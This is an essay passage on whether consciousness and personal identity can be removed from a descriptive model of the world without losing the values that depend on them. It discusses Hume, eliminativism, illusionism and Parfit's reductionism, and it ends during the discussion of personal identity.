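# Can consciousness and personal identity be dropped from a descriptive model of the world while values are kept?

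## What does it mean to drop a concept and keep a value?

Much of ordinary morality depends on the concepts of consciousness and personal identity. Most people think suffering is bad because of how it feels to whoever suffers. They save for their own old age, compensate the people they have wronged, and want courts to punish the man who committed the crime, not his double. Some philosophers argue that an accurate account of the world needs neither concept. If they are right, it is unclear what happens to the values that depend on them. This is a question for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true.

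Suppose a woman is in hospital with a broken wrist, and a neurologist with unlimited time and perfect instruments writes a complete physical account of her next hour. It covers the ions crossing nerve membranes in her forearm, the signals travelling up her spinal cord, the activity across her brain, the stress hormones in her blood and the movements of her larynx. A reader could use it to predict correctly that a dose of morphine will stop her cries. The account never uses the words "pain" or "she", but a reader who finishes it thinks that this pain is bad for her.

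The neurologist has written a descriptive model, an account of the world that people judge only by how well it describes and predicts, and that contains no claims about what is good or required. The ontology of a model is the stock of objects, properties and states in which its author states it, here ions, cells, hormones and the like. The reader has a value commitment, a judgement about what is good, bad, owed or worth caring about that a person is unwilling to give up lightly. That judgement mentions a feeling and a person, and the neurologist's ontology seems to contain neither. (Some writers call it an ontological crisis when an agent has values stated in an ontology that it no longer accepts.)

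### The gap between "is" and "ought"

In 1740, David Hume ended *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, by complaining that other moralists reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then slide into what ought and ought not to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading took this as a thesis of logic, which R. M. Hare and others call "Hume's Law", that no evaluative conclusion validly follows from purely factual premises. Other interpreters read the passage as a weaker claim. On one such reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral concepts, but once they have the concepts they may reach particular moral conclusions from facts.

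If the strong reading is correct, there is a quick argument that dropping a concept doesn't threaten any value. If no description entails a value, no change of description can refute one, so a reader can remove "pain" and "she" from her description of the world and keep all her values unchanged.

The argument fails because a value that does not follow from any description still has to apply to something described. Hume himself wrote that reason can influence conduct by finding the means to an end, and also by informing us of the existence of something that is a "proper object" of a passion. His example is a man who sees a fruit at a distance and wrongly believes it is delicious. When the man bites into it and discovers his mistake, his desire for a pleasant fruit has no object, although nobody has derived an "ought" from an "is". If it turned out that nothing in the world was pain, concern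 about pain would also have no object.

A principle that many philosophers accept also supports this view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* states it, there can be no ethical difference between two states of affairs without some natural difference between them. If two hospital wards are alike down to the last ion, it is very odd to claim that only one of them contains something bad. So a reader who thinks the patient was worse off before the morphine than after it must be able to point to some natural difference, and the neurologist's account contains many. She cannot work out from the principle alone which of them matters, or why.

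Hume thought this sort of revision would have little or no influence on practice. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but never the vice, until you look into your own breast and find a sentiment of disapproval. He compared vice to heat and colour, which the science of his day had moved out of objects and into the perceiver. His reassurance is hard to extend to pain, because it depends on our sentiments being real. He wrote that "nothing can be more real, or concern us more, than our own sentiments", meaning sentiments of pleasure and uneasiness, and a critic of consciousness proposes to remove exactly those states from the descriptive model.

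### Eliminating, reducing and reconceptualising

Eliminating a concept means no longer using it, either because it refers to nothing or because it serves no purpose. Reducing a concept means keeping it and identifying what it refers to with something describable in other terms. Reconceptualising means keeping the word, or its role, while changing what it applies to.

The history of heat includes both an elimination and a reduction. Read the Sequences' *Heat vs. Motion* recalls that the kinetic theory, which identifies heat with motion, once competed with the theory of caloric, a fluid supposed to flow from hot objects to cold ones. Scientists dropped caloric but kept heat, and people who disliked burning a hand on the stove did not have to reconsider that dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* makes the same contrast with light and demons. Physicists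 identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and never concluded that there was no light. Demons, by contrast, were dropped, because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is close enough to a malevolent spirit to count as a demon.

In *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik compares consciousness to élan vital, the force that was supposed to set living things apart from dead matter. One can identify élan vital with the set of properties that define life, drop it as imprecise, or stretch it to say that everything has a trace of life, since even atoms respond to stimuli in a sense. Likewise, one can identify consciousness with certain algorithms that physical processes perform to varying degrees, replace the term with more exact descriptions of what brains do, or say that consciousness is present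 in all computation. Tomasik holds that these views differ only in wording and imagery, not in what they imply about the world.

Some philosophers have made claims similar to Tomasik's. W. V. O. Quine wrote in 1960 that there is no real distinction between eliminating mental states and explaining them as bodily states, and Tomasik quotes David Chalmers, a prominent critic of materialism, as saying that eliminativism and a purely functional definition of consciousness differ only in terminology. William Lycan and George Pappas disagreed in 1972, arguing that mental terms pick out either nothing or states of the brain, and that a theorist has to choose. Tomasik's claim seems right for anyone who already believes that there is no further fact about experience beyond the functional facts. Someone who believes in a further fact will think that two of the views leave it out and that panpsychism,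 on its usual reading, puts it everywhere, so they have no reason to accept that all three describe the same world.

### Dropping the word and dropping the thing

"Eliminate" is ambiguous. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish entity eliminativism, the claim that some thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, the claim that scientists should stop talking and thinking in terms of it. Neither implies the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to keep using the idea because it helped them make predictions. Conversely, a category can have real members and still be useless to a science. Weeds are the standard example, since they exist but botanists should not classify plants that way.

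Discourse eliminativism also carries a burden of proof that denying an entity does not. Scientists rarely give up a way of talking just because it has faults, and as Irvine and Sprevak point out, somebody has to show them a better one. The claim covers only serious science, so someone can think neuroscientists should stop using the word "pain" and see nothing wrong with a nurse using it.

Dropping a concept can mean deciding that a word is a poor way to describe something real, or deciding that the thing doesn't exist, and the effect on values depends heavily on which is meant. A gardener who learns that botany has no category of weeds still has her reason for pulling up the bindweed. An exorcist who learns that there are no demons has lost his reason for performing exorcisms, though there may still be a sick man in the room who needs help. For most of his essay, Tomasik treats consciousness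 like the weed. He accepts that it exists but thinks "conscious" is a poor word for describing what minds do. In a later part he goes further and says that consciousness does not exist, then in the next sentence proposes to find out what people are pointing at when they try to reduce conscious suffering. His position there is much closer to that of an exorcist who has stopped believing in demons but still sees a sick man.

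### What "conscious" and "same person" can mean

We should know what a word stands for before we drop it, and "conscious" stands for several things. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and compares it to the "degree of heat" that Florentine experimenters measured in the seventeenth century. They had one word for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they tested how much ice each could melt in a given time.

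The relevant distinction is Block's, between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. He admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling and having pains. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Speech is the least important of these, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. One kind of consciousness can apparently occur without the other. For example, someone deep in conversation notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's description, she was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon.

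The neurologist's account can include access consciousness, because access is a matter of which signals reach which systems and what they do there. The dispute is over phenomenal consciousness, which illusionists hold only seems to exist. It extends to sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states and especially for ones that feel good or bad. Tomasik suggests replacing "conscious", in the human case, with something like "globally available". This captures the access sense, but whether it captures anything else depends on what one already thinks about phenomenal consciousness.

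"The same" is ambiguous too. In the stock examples from an introductory Broadview Press textbook, two new dimes are qualitatively identical, meaning they have the same characteristics. The man you just bumped into and the boy you sat next to in third grade are numerically identical, meaning they are one individual, however little they now have in common. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) explains, the philosophical question of personal identity is what makes a ten-year-old and a fifty-year-old numerically identical, if they are.

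Suppose the patient lets a surgeon reset her wrist, which will hurt, so that she can use the hand in spring. We would ordinarily call this prudent, because she will be the woman with the good hand in spring. A twin sister's good hand would not make the pain worthwhile for her in the same way, even if nobody could tell the sisters apart. The neurologist can record every resemblance and every causal link between the body in the bed and the body in spring. According to reductionists about persons, identity over time consists only in physical and psychological facts of that general kind.

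### Three tests of keeping a value

Someone who says that a value has survived the loss of its concept may mean that the new version leads to the same verdicts about what is good, bad or worse than something else, that it does so for the same reasons, or that it motivates people to act as strongly as before. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others.

Tomasik writes that, in principle, people could think only in terms of physical processes without losing anything ethically important, since conscious and unconscious human patients have clearly different patterns of brain activity and every needed distinction could be drawn from those. Yet he also reports that thinking this way has persuaded him to give a little moral weight to bacteria and plants, and perhaps even to the simplest events in physics. If the old and new vocabularies describe the same facts, no newly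 discovered fact can have changed his moral judgments. He would presumably answer that there was a prejudice in the old vocabulary in favour of minds like ours. That may be true, but it is an argument for changing a value, so it can't also show that he kept the same one.

Now imagine a hospital that does better. Its staff have stopped using the word "pain". They treat a certain pattern of neural activity as bad because the patient's own brain works to end it. The pattern occurs in all and only the patients they would once have described as being in pain, and its strength matches the old severity ratings. Every patient gets the same dose of morphine at the same hour as before, so the staff's verdicts are unchanged, but their reason for them is different. Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, observes that people think pain is bad because it feels awful.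 In his terms, the awful feel is the value-making property, the property that makes the situation bad. The hospital has replaced it with the property of being a state that the brain works to end.

The difference shows only in imaginary cases, such as a creature whose brain works to end such a state while the creature feels nothing. Kammerer takes creatures of this kind, which philosophers call zombies, to be at least conceivable. The hospital's rule counts the creature's state as bad, but the old reason, that such states feel awful, doesn't apply to it. So a claim to have preserved the verdicts must specify which cases it covers, since the rule and the old reason can agree about every actual patient and still disagree about imaginary ones. A successful reduction would avoid this problem. If the awful feeling is the neural pattern, then citing the feeling and citing the pattern give the same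 reason in different words, much as heat and molecular motion are the same thing.

Losing the old reason for a value can be fine, because a better one may replace it. A doctor treating a man's convulsions agrees with the exorcist that somebody should help him, but has a much better reason for thinking so. Pain is a harder case, because many people think the way it feels is all that is wrong with it.

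Motivation is partly an empirical matter. Tomasik describes a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat in purely physical terms: aversive signals broadcast through its brain, an active fear system, stress hormones, and lasting changes in the strength of its synapses. Reading this list, he feels "almost as much empathy" as when he imagines the fish in agony. But he adds that he was already heavily committed to reducing suffering before he adopted the view, so his reaction is not much of a guide to other people's. He cites work by Anthony Jack and colleagues suggesting that the brain has trouble reasoning socially and physically at the same time. He also worries that people who look at brains only as physical objects will come to prefer the complicated and interesting ones. If they did, losing feeling for the fish would eventually change their moral judgments too.

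## Does predicting the world require the concept of consciousness?

With unlimited time and perfect instruments, the neurologist produced an account that never used the word "pain" but still allowed a reader to make correct predictions. Nobody has such time or instruments, so predicting the world in practice may still require a concept of consciousness. A descriptive model also has to describe the world, and feelings may be part of what there is to describe.

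There are three main arguments for leaving the concept out. The redundancy argument is that "conscious" only summarises capacities that a model could list one by one. The vagueness argument is that the word is too imprecise for "Is this thing conscious?" to have an answer. The debunking argument is that we can explain why people believe they have phenomenal states without supposing that they have any. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. The debunking argument would show that the word never referred to anything, whereas the redundancy argument would show only that we can do without it.

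### Redundancy

*Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept*, a 2014 post on the web forum LessWrong, starts with the concept of intelligence. Its author used to think of intelligence as a mysterious force that makes people succeed, but came to see it as a lossy summary of who succeeds at what, one that leaves out some of the details. The post gives an example of how such summaries can mislead. Alpha beats Beta at every sport except half-court basketball, which Beta always wins. If you give Alpha a "Sports Quotient" of 100 and Beta one of 10, and use these scores to predict tonight's half-court game, you will pick Alpha, whereas their earlier half-court games would have led you to pick Beta.

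The argument about consciousness has two premises: calling something conscious is at best shorthand for saying that it has certain abilities or behaves in certain ways, and a true shorthand adds no information to what it abbreviates. It follows that anyone who has the full list of abilities can stop using the word without losing anything. For example, if a child asks why we don't politely ask a virus to stop multiplying, a decent answer is that it isn't conscious. Someone who knows the biology can instead give the reason directly, which is that a virus has none of the physical machinery by which speech changes what a listener does. The post's author found only one kind of sentence that seemed impossible to write without the word, which was moral claims such as "We shouldn't eat chickens because they're conscious."

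Two people could agree on everything a chicken can detect, remember and avoid, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. The post's author struggles to see what they could be disagreeing about, apart from how to use a word. Tomasik takes the same view of pain in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He discusses a table in which Sneddon and colleagues (2014) compare the evidence for pain in different groups of animals. They treat the behaviours listed as signs of a separate experience of pain that an animal either has or lacks. Tomasik thinks the behaviours and the processing behind them are parts of what we mean by "pain". Asked whether insects feel pain, he would rather describe what their nervous systems do than answer yes or no.

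An early commenter on the LessWrong post rejected the first premise. They reported "a certain sense of my own presence", said this was what they meant by "conscious", and complained that the post had left it out. On this view, a complete list of the chicken's abilities could still leave open whether the chicken feels anything. The redundancy argument assumes that being conscious consists in having the abilities, so it gives an opponent who thinks otherwise no reason to change their mind.

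The second premise is true, but it only helps people who have the list. If you have never seen Alpha or Beta play half-court basketball and can't find any records, the Sports Quotients are your best evidence, and for most sports you would get the right answer from them. We are nearly always in this position with human brains. An anaesthetist who wants to know whether her patient is conscious asks him to squeeze her hand. If he does, she expects that he can also answer questions, will object to being cut, and will remember all this tomorrow. She can predict so much from one squeeze because these abilities usually come and go together.

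The abilities we group under "consciousness" sometimes occur separately. Another commenter on the post describes patients given a light dose of propofol for a gastroscopy, who are awake enough to try to wiggle free and to notice the people around them, but afterwards remember nothing. A doctor who knows only that such a patient was "conscious", or only that he wasn't, will predict something wrongly, as the person with the Sports Quotients did. The redundancy argument therefore shows that an ideal predictor could manage without the concept, but not that the anaesthetist could, and the LessWrong post itself grants that the word is sometimes a useful shorthand.

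### Experiments on conscious and unconscious perception

Scientists also seem to use the concept productively. In a typical experiment, a screen shows a word for a few hundredths of a second and then a meaningless pattern. If the timing is right, people report seeing the word on some trials but not on others, although it is shown for the same time on both. A word they say they missed can still influence what they do next, for example by speeding up their response to a related word. The experimenters then compare brain activity on the two kinds of trial to find what is special about conscious perception. A concept that helps people find stable differences of this kind appears to be worth keeping in a science.

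An eliminativist can answer that the experimenters sorted the trials by what the participants reported, so they could label the two groups "reported" and "unreported" and keep every finding. A defender of the concept will reply that a report is only evidence of consciousness. A paralysed man may see the word and be unable to say so, and Block's listener heard the drill long before she could have mentioned it. This seems right, but any substitute researchers use for a report, such as an eye movement, a later memory or a good guess, is one more item for the list of abilities. When these signs conflict, someone has to decide which one counts as the mark of consciousness.

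Irvine describes her position as scientific eliminativism about the concept of consciousness. Her chapter with Sprevak sets out the burden of proof on anyone who wants scientists to drop a way of talking, and it isn't clear that anyone has fully met that burden here. Words like "reported" and "remembered" are more exact than "conscious" for recording results, but it is less clear that they are better for deciding what to study. Researchers who had never wondered about consciousness might not have thought of comparing these trials. That is a good reason for a working scientist to keep the concept of access consciousness, since the experiments measure what information is available for report, memory and action. They don't show that anyone needs the phenomenal concept to predict the results.

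### Vagueness

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, complains that debates about consciousness are mostly "intuition jousting", in which each side reports its own strong intuitions and remains unmoved by the other's. He wants an argument that does not rely on intuition. It depends on his definition of what it takes for a property to exist, which is that someone who knew everything relevant and had all the power they needed would be able to sort nearly all entities by whether, and how far, they have the property. The argument, slightly rearranged, is as follows.

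1. The common definitions of consciousness, such as there being "something it is like" to be an entity, are imprecise.
2. When people ask "Is this computer program conscious?", they assume that the question has a correct answer which somebody could in principle discover.
3. So the definitions do not fit the way people use the word.
4. A property exists only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could sort entities by it.
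5. Nobody, however knowledgeable, could sort entities by a property with so imprecise a definition.
6. So consciousness does not exist.

To support the fifth step, Anthis asks us to imagine that people build a sophisticated AI and understand every detail of how it works. He thinks the usual definitions of consciousness would give them nothing to look for if they wanted to find out whether it was conscious. He compares this to showing you a sheet of paper with circles, triangles and squiggles on it, pointing to one shape and saying, "That is a baltad." You couldn't sort the other shapes into baltads and non-baltads, even with more examples, because he made up the word and has no definition in mind.

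Anthis denies consciousness-as-property, a feature that other people, octopuses and programs either have or lack. He allows that consciousness-as-self-reference, each person's ability to attend to what is going on in their own mind and refer to it as "this", may be undeniable. He thinks that people who ask whether an entity is conscious are combining two questions. The first is what mental capacities the entity has, which scientists can investigate. The second is which capacities we want to count as parts of consciousness, which we have to decide, much as astronomers narrowed the word "star" so that it no longer covered every small bright object in the sky.

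Anthis's definition of existence is very demanding. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, wetness and brightness do not exist either. He thinks this is harmless because nobody spends decades researching whether a raincoat is wet, and everyone understands that the answer depends on how we use the word. But readers told that consciousness does not exist will naturally think this means more than that consciousness is only as real as wetness. Anthis offers them a weaker version, that the argument shows only that consciousness is vaguer than we make it out to be, and he doesn't object to people using "conscious" for a loose cluster of things. This version is much easier to accept, and it gives us a reason to stop demanding a yes or no about every creature and program. It doesn't justify removing the word from a descriptive model, though, because people make good predictions with vague words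 all the time, such as "heavy rain by evening".

Another objection is that examples can fix the meaning of a word even when nobody can define it. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *New essay in draft*, defines phenomenal consciousness by positive examples, including sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams, and negative ones, including the release of growth hormone. He thinks philosophers can accept this definition without accepting dualism, the view that mental states are something over and above the physical, or the view that we can't be wrong about our own minds. Similarly, people could point at samples of gold long before chemistry, and it's plausible that they were already talking about the element and could be wrong about a lump of fool's gold. Anthis underrates pointing when he holds that nobody could discover whether a lump of ore was gold until people had decided what gold was. Pointing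 can fix a meaning when the samples have something in common, and his baltads have nothing in common because he stipulated that there was nothing behind the word. Neuroscientists could find out whether Schwitzgebel's positive examples share some mechanism that the negative ones lack. Even then, we would have to decide what to say about a machine that did the same job with different parts.

Someone who believes that there is a further fact about experience will object to the fifth step. They will say that there either is or isn't something it is like to be an octopus, and that a being who knew everything would know which, however flawed our definitions are. Anthis quotes David Papineau, a physicalist, who says that our concepts are vague but that what it is like to be the octopus need not be. Anthis replies that each of us can learn only about our own case through introspection, and that human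 intuitions about these questions are unreliable because our ancestors never got any feedback on them. He also concedes that his argument rests on whether we accept or reject the intuition that consciousness exists. This is a large concession, because he set out to avoid intuitions. To persuade someone who believes in a further fact, he needs a separate argument that the intuition is mistaken.

### Debunking

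Illusionists try to supply that argument. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, introduces the view by imagining that we come across people who seem to move objects with their minds. We could accept that they do, and either revise physics to include psychic forces or explain the movement with known forces such as electromagnetism. Or we could conclude that they don't, and try to find out how the illusion works. Frankish recommends the last approach for phenomenal consciousness, which means explaining why our experiences seem to have qualitative feels without supposing that they have any.

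Strong illusionists say that introspection is responding to something physical with nothing "feely" about it, which Frankish calls a quasi-phenomenal property. Weak illusionists accept that experiences have phenomenal feels and think introspection is wrong only about what the feels are like, for instance when it presents them as private or impossible to describe. To show how the strong version could be true, Frankish borrows an example from Nicholas Humphrey. Richard Gregory built an ungainly but perfectly possible object that, from a single angle, looks exactly like a Penrose triangle, a solid triangle whose sides could not meet in three-dimensional space. On the strong illusionist view, introspection gives each of us a single angle on our own brain. Learning about the trick doesn't make the triangle go away, and Frankish expects that people who accept illusionism will still be strongly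 inclined to judge that their experiences have feels.

The debunking argument starts from the meta-problem, which Chalmers (2018) describes in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* as the problem of explaining why we think there is a problem of consciousness. What he calls the hard problem is explaining why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. The meta-problem looks easier because thinking and saying that consciousness is mysterious are things people do, and science is fairly good at explaining those. In *Papers on consciousness*, the annotated list on his website, Chalmers remarks that it is odd that our claims about consciousness should have a reductive explanation even if consciousness itself has none.

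Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, sets out the resulting argument to attack it. The first premise is that our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness. The second is that if they have such an explanation, they are not justified. The argument concludes that they are not justified. Frankish compares these beliefs to belief in God or in UFOs. If we can explain everything people believe about UFOs by causes unconnected with UFOs, we have a reason to discount the beliefs. Nobody yet has the explanation described in the first premise, so for now the argument relies on a prediction about future science.

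### Consciousness without effects

The debunking argument is most powerful against people who think phenomenal consciousness is not physical. Most of them accept that physical events have sufficient physical causes. If so, the physical facts about the woman in hospital already account for her cries, her tears and the movements of her larynx when she says "it hurts". Let P be the complete physical history up to this moment together with the laws of physics, let Q be the claim that she is feeling a non-physical pain, and let E be any later physical event. Then

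Pr(E | P and Q) = Pr(E | P).

Once you know P, learning Q does not change the probability of anything physical. Her zombie duplicate would say "it hurts" in the same tone and deny just as firmly that she was a zombie.

People who believe in non-physical consciousness have two reasons not to give it up as scientists gave up caloric. The first is that they never introduced it to explain behaviour. An astronomer who posits an unseen planet only to explain a wobble in another planet's orbit should drop the idea if the wobble turns out to have a different cause, but an astronomer who is looking at the planet through a telescope should not. Defenders of non-physical consciousness think they are in the second astronomer's position with respect to their own feelings. They regard experience as a datum that a theory has to account for.

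The second reason is that the equation covers only physical events, and people want to predict more than those. Before the surgeon resets her wrist, the patient wants to know how much it will hurt. If she is asking about a non-physical feeling, her question remains unanswered even if a model correctly predicts every movement of her body and every signal in her brain. The model is complete only if there are no such feelings, and the two sides disagree about whether there are. So a lack of effects can't by itself show that such feelings don't exist.

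But if the pain has no effects, it is not the reason she says that it hurts. Chalmers holds that we are directly acquainted with our phenomenal properties, with no causal process in between that could go wrong. Frankish replies that a person has to represent a property mentally to think or talk about it, and representations can be false, so any certainty that acquaintance provides could not extend to what she says or even thinks. Galen Strawson and others try to give feelings effects by treating phenomenal properties as the inner nature of physical things. Frankish objects that this makes all physical causation phenomenal.

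### Is experience a datum?

In *The Consciousness Deniers*, published in The New York Review of Books, Strawson calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made, and in *A hundred years of consciousness* he describes it as the denial of something we know with certainty to exist. Daniel Dennett, one of his main targets, replied in The New York Review of Books that consciousness does exist but isn't what most people think it is. They disagree partly because they use the word differently. Dennett is happy to say that people are conscious as long as the word doesn't imply phenomenal feels, while Strawson includes those feels in its meaning and thinks they are what we are certain of.

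Balog gives more of an argument against illusionism than Strawson does. Suppose you attend to a pain you are having now and think, "This exists." On her account, the thought is about the pain because the pain itself is part of the thought, so the concept can't apply when the experience is missing. She puts the illusionist's claim in the first person: I am aware of what appears to be *q*, but *q* does not exist. She thinks this refutes itself, because with experiences the appearance and the reality are the same thing. She sees this as a special case of Descartes's point that he could not be deceived about the fact that he was thinking.

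Frankish replies that it depends on what "appears" means. If something appearing to you means that you have an experience with a certain feel, then it trivially follows that the feel exists. Illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having an experience with that feel, and a representation does not have to possess what it represents. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his response to a set of commentaries, Frankish adds that it begs the question to assume that phenomenal feels are what we need to explain. In his view, we need to explain what we call "conscious experience", and whether it involves real feels or the illusion of them is still open.

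He also uses an example of Dennett's to suggest that realists don't clearly understand the supposed datum. People often fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if a brief blank or pattern separates each version from the next. If their phenomenal experience changes along with the picture, then it can change repeatedly without their noticing, and they are not authorities on it. If it changes only when they notice, then their own judgements seem to create it.

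This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks we can't be wrong about our experiences, but a smaller one for someone who claims only that we have them. I may be unsure how many colours I can see at the edge of my visual field and still have no doubt that I can see something. *Sceptical Alternatives* (2018) defends a position of this kind, called modest realism, on which experiences exist but we can be wrong about them. Balog also accepts that introspection is a poor guide to our motives and to peripheral vision, but denies that this casts doubt on a pain someone is attending to now.

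Her next objection is harder to answer. We can explain how people came to have a concept of ghosts, because we know what kinds of appearances misled them. Illusionists have to explain how people came to have rich and vivid concepts of countless different feels if nothing has ever had a feel. Frankish suggests that a concept might get its content from its role in a person's thinking, including its links with sensations, memories and behaviour. Balog calls this hand-waving, and Frankish wrote in 2016 that illusionists could at best offer "vague sketches" of how the illusion arises. He thinks we should pursue the research and see whether our intuitions weaken. That is reasonable advice about what to study, but a less convincing reason to believe now that nobody has ever felt anything.

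If illusionists are right, prediction may still require the concept of consciousness, for two reasons. First, people believe that they are conscious and act on that belief, so a complete account of the woman in hospital has to include her thought that it hurts, just as a biography of an exorcist has to include his belief in demons, whether or not the biographer shares it. Second, predictors like the anaesthetist need summaries. Frankish points out that the quickest way to find objects like Gregory's is to look for things that seem to be Penrose triangles, since they may have nothing else in common that an observer could easily use. Similarly, our concepts of phenomenal feels might pick out a messy collection of brain states that are useful to track, while misdescribing every one of them. In that case, a concept can be indispensable to predictors like us even though nothing in the world fits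 it, so the usefulness of "conscious" is not much evidence that phenomenal feels exist.

### If consciousness is physical

Balog is a physicalist, and she rejects the first premise of the debunking argument. Suppose a pain is a certain state of the brain. A neuroscientist who explains why the patient believes she is in pain will presumably mention that state, under some technical name. The explanation never uses the word "pain", but it is not independent of pain, any more than an explanation that mentions H₂O is independent of water. On this view, the neurologist's account already included the patient's pain. This seems to be a good answer to the debunking argument, which works only if we already assume that consciousness is something other than what goes on in the brain.

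Frankish partly anticipates this. He presents the debunking argument as applying to consciousness conceived as non-physical, and he has a different argument against physicalists like Balog. Phenomenal feels seem to resist every physical explanation, and he thinks the simplest hypothesis about something that looks so anomalous is that it is an illusion. If weak illusionists strip the feels of everything that seems incompatible with physics, such as their privacy and simplicity, he doubts that what remains deserves to be called a feel. Balog replies that the resistance comes from the special way we think about our own experiences. The concepts we use for this contain the experiences themselves, so they give us no hint that the experiences are also brain states, and we would find the connection baffling even if physicalism were true. She thinks physicalists and dualists are at a stalemate, because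 each side can explain everything if it is granted one assumption that the other rejects.

*Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* concludes that illusionists and physicalists like Balog differ only about how to make an indeterminate term precise. These physicalists hold that consciousness is physical, although we could not work this out just by thinking about the concepts. Illusionists use "conscious" for something that no physical state could be, so they say that nothing is conscious, while the physicalists use it for whatever state we are in when we use the word, so they say that we are conscious. If this is right, the two camps could share one descriptive model and disagree only about how to label part of it. Strawson and dualists would reject that model, however, because they think that a description which mentions only what physics mentions leaves out the feeling.

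Solving the meta-problem may not help to decide between them. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that each of the main positions can explain why people say that consciousness is puzzling, and that we can't tell which explanation is correct without first taking a side. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano nevertheless treats illusionism as a framework for building particular theories, and he proposes six. He expects any workable theory to include some element of illusionism because the brain's internal models are never fully accurate. But that observation supports only the weak form of illusionism, because a model can be inaccurate about something that exists, as most of the brain's models presumably are.

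Balog thinks the phenomenal concept is irreplaceable for one purpose, which is explanation rather than prediction. A sufficiently good neuroscientist could predict that the patient will one day ask why a signal in her nerves should feel like *this*. But the patient is puzzled because she can't see how what she thinks of as a feeling fits with what she thinks of as a signal. According to Balog, we can explain her puzzlement only if we too think of the feeling as a feeling, and a purely physical account lacks the vocabulary to do that even if it leaves out nothing that exists.

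## Does describing the world require the concept of a persisting person?

The neurologist's account of the hospital patient left out "she" as well as "pain". If the account covered six months instead of an hour, it would include the operation on the wrist, the weeks in plaster and a spring morning when a hand opens a jar without trouble. It would follow one body throughout and explain how the state of its brain in autumn affected the state of its brain in spring. It would leave out the statement that the woman with the jar is the woman who had the operation, but the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that anyone who knows the rest already knows this.

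### Reductionism about persons

Parfit was a reductionist about persons, which he defined as accepting two claims. The first is that a person's identity over time just consists in certain more particular facts. The second is that somebody could describe those facts impersonally, without presupposing that a person at one time is the same as a person at another, and without saying that the experiences belong to anyone or even that the person exists. Non-reductionists reject at least one of these claims. Many believe that each of us is something separate from our brain, body and experiences, such as a soul. Others deny this but still hold that identity is a further fact, beyond the physical and psychological ones.

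Parfit infers that someone could describe reality completely without ever claiming that persons exist. This seems to contradict his view that persons do exist, but he answers that one thing can have two names. An astronomer who lists Venus omits nothing by leaving out the Evening Star, because they are the same planet. Similarly, if a person just is a certain brain and body together with a series of connected physical and mental events, then anyone who has described all of these has already described the person.

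Parfit prefers a version on which a person is distinct from these things, roughly as France is distinct from its citizens and territory. A historian could describe the land, the citizens and everything they did together without stating that France exists, but a reader who understood what a nation is could work it out. Parfit concedes that, on this version, a description that leaves out persons is less obviously complete. On either version he reduces persons, as physicists reduced heat, and does not eliminate them.

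An impersonal account will still contain the word "I", since the neurologist has to report thoughts such as "I'll be glad of this in spring" to explain why the patient signs the consent form. But the neurologist can report such a thought without assuming that a persisting person exists.

### Connectedness and continuity

Reductionists disagree about what the more particular facts are. On what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist as long as enough of her brain survives as the brain of a living person and nobody else has enough of it. The main alternative descends from John Locke, who thought that memory makes someone the same person over time, and that a man can't have committed a crime unless he now remembers it. Taken strictly, this is false, because Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning but had certainly done so.

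To repair Locke's view, Parfit counts other direct links besides memory, such as carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when direct links of any of these kinds hold between them. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many direct links over a day as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

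He needs chains because identity is transitive: if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a woman loses one per cent of her remaining links with any given day as each further day passes. She then keeps 99 per cent of her links with yesterday but less than 3 per cent of her links with the same date last year. Because each day in between is strongly connected to the next, she is still continuous with the woman she was a year ago, though not strongly connected to her.

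The Psychological Criterion is then as follows. X today is the same person as Y at some past time if and only if

1. X is psychologically continuous with Y,
2. this continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. nobody else is also psychologically continuous with Y.

The third condition deals with imaginary cases in which one person's psychology continues in two bodies. On the second condition, some reductionists require the normal cause, which involves the survival of the brain, while others accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. They therefore disagree about teletransportation, in which a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, and another machine builds an exact copy on Mars. But they agree about what the existence of actual people involves.

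### The combined spectrum

If identity consists in facts like these, they may not always settle it. Parfit's example is a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. If the old rules don't cover reviving the club, and the members have no view, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club or a new one exactly like it. Yet there is nothing left to find out, because we already know who met whom, when, and under which rules. Parfit calls a question empty when people can know everything about what happened without answering it.

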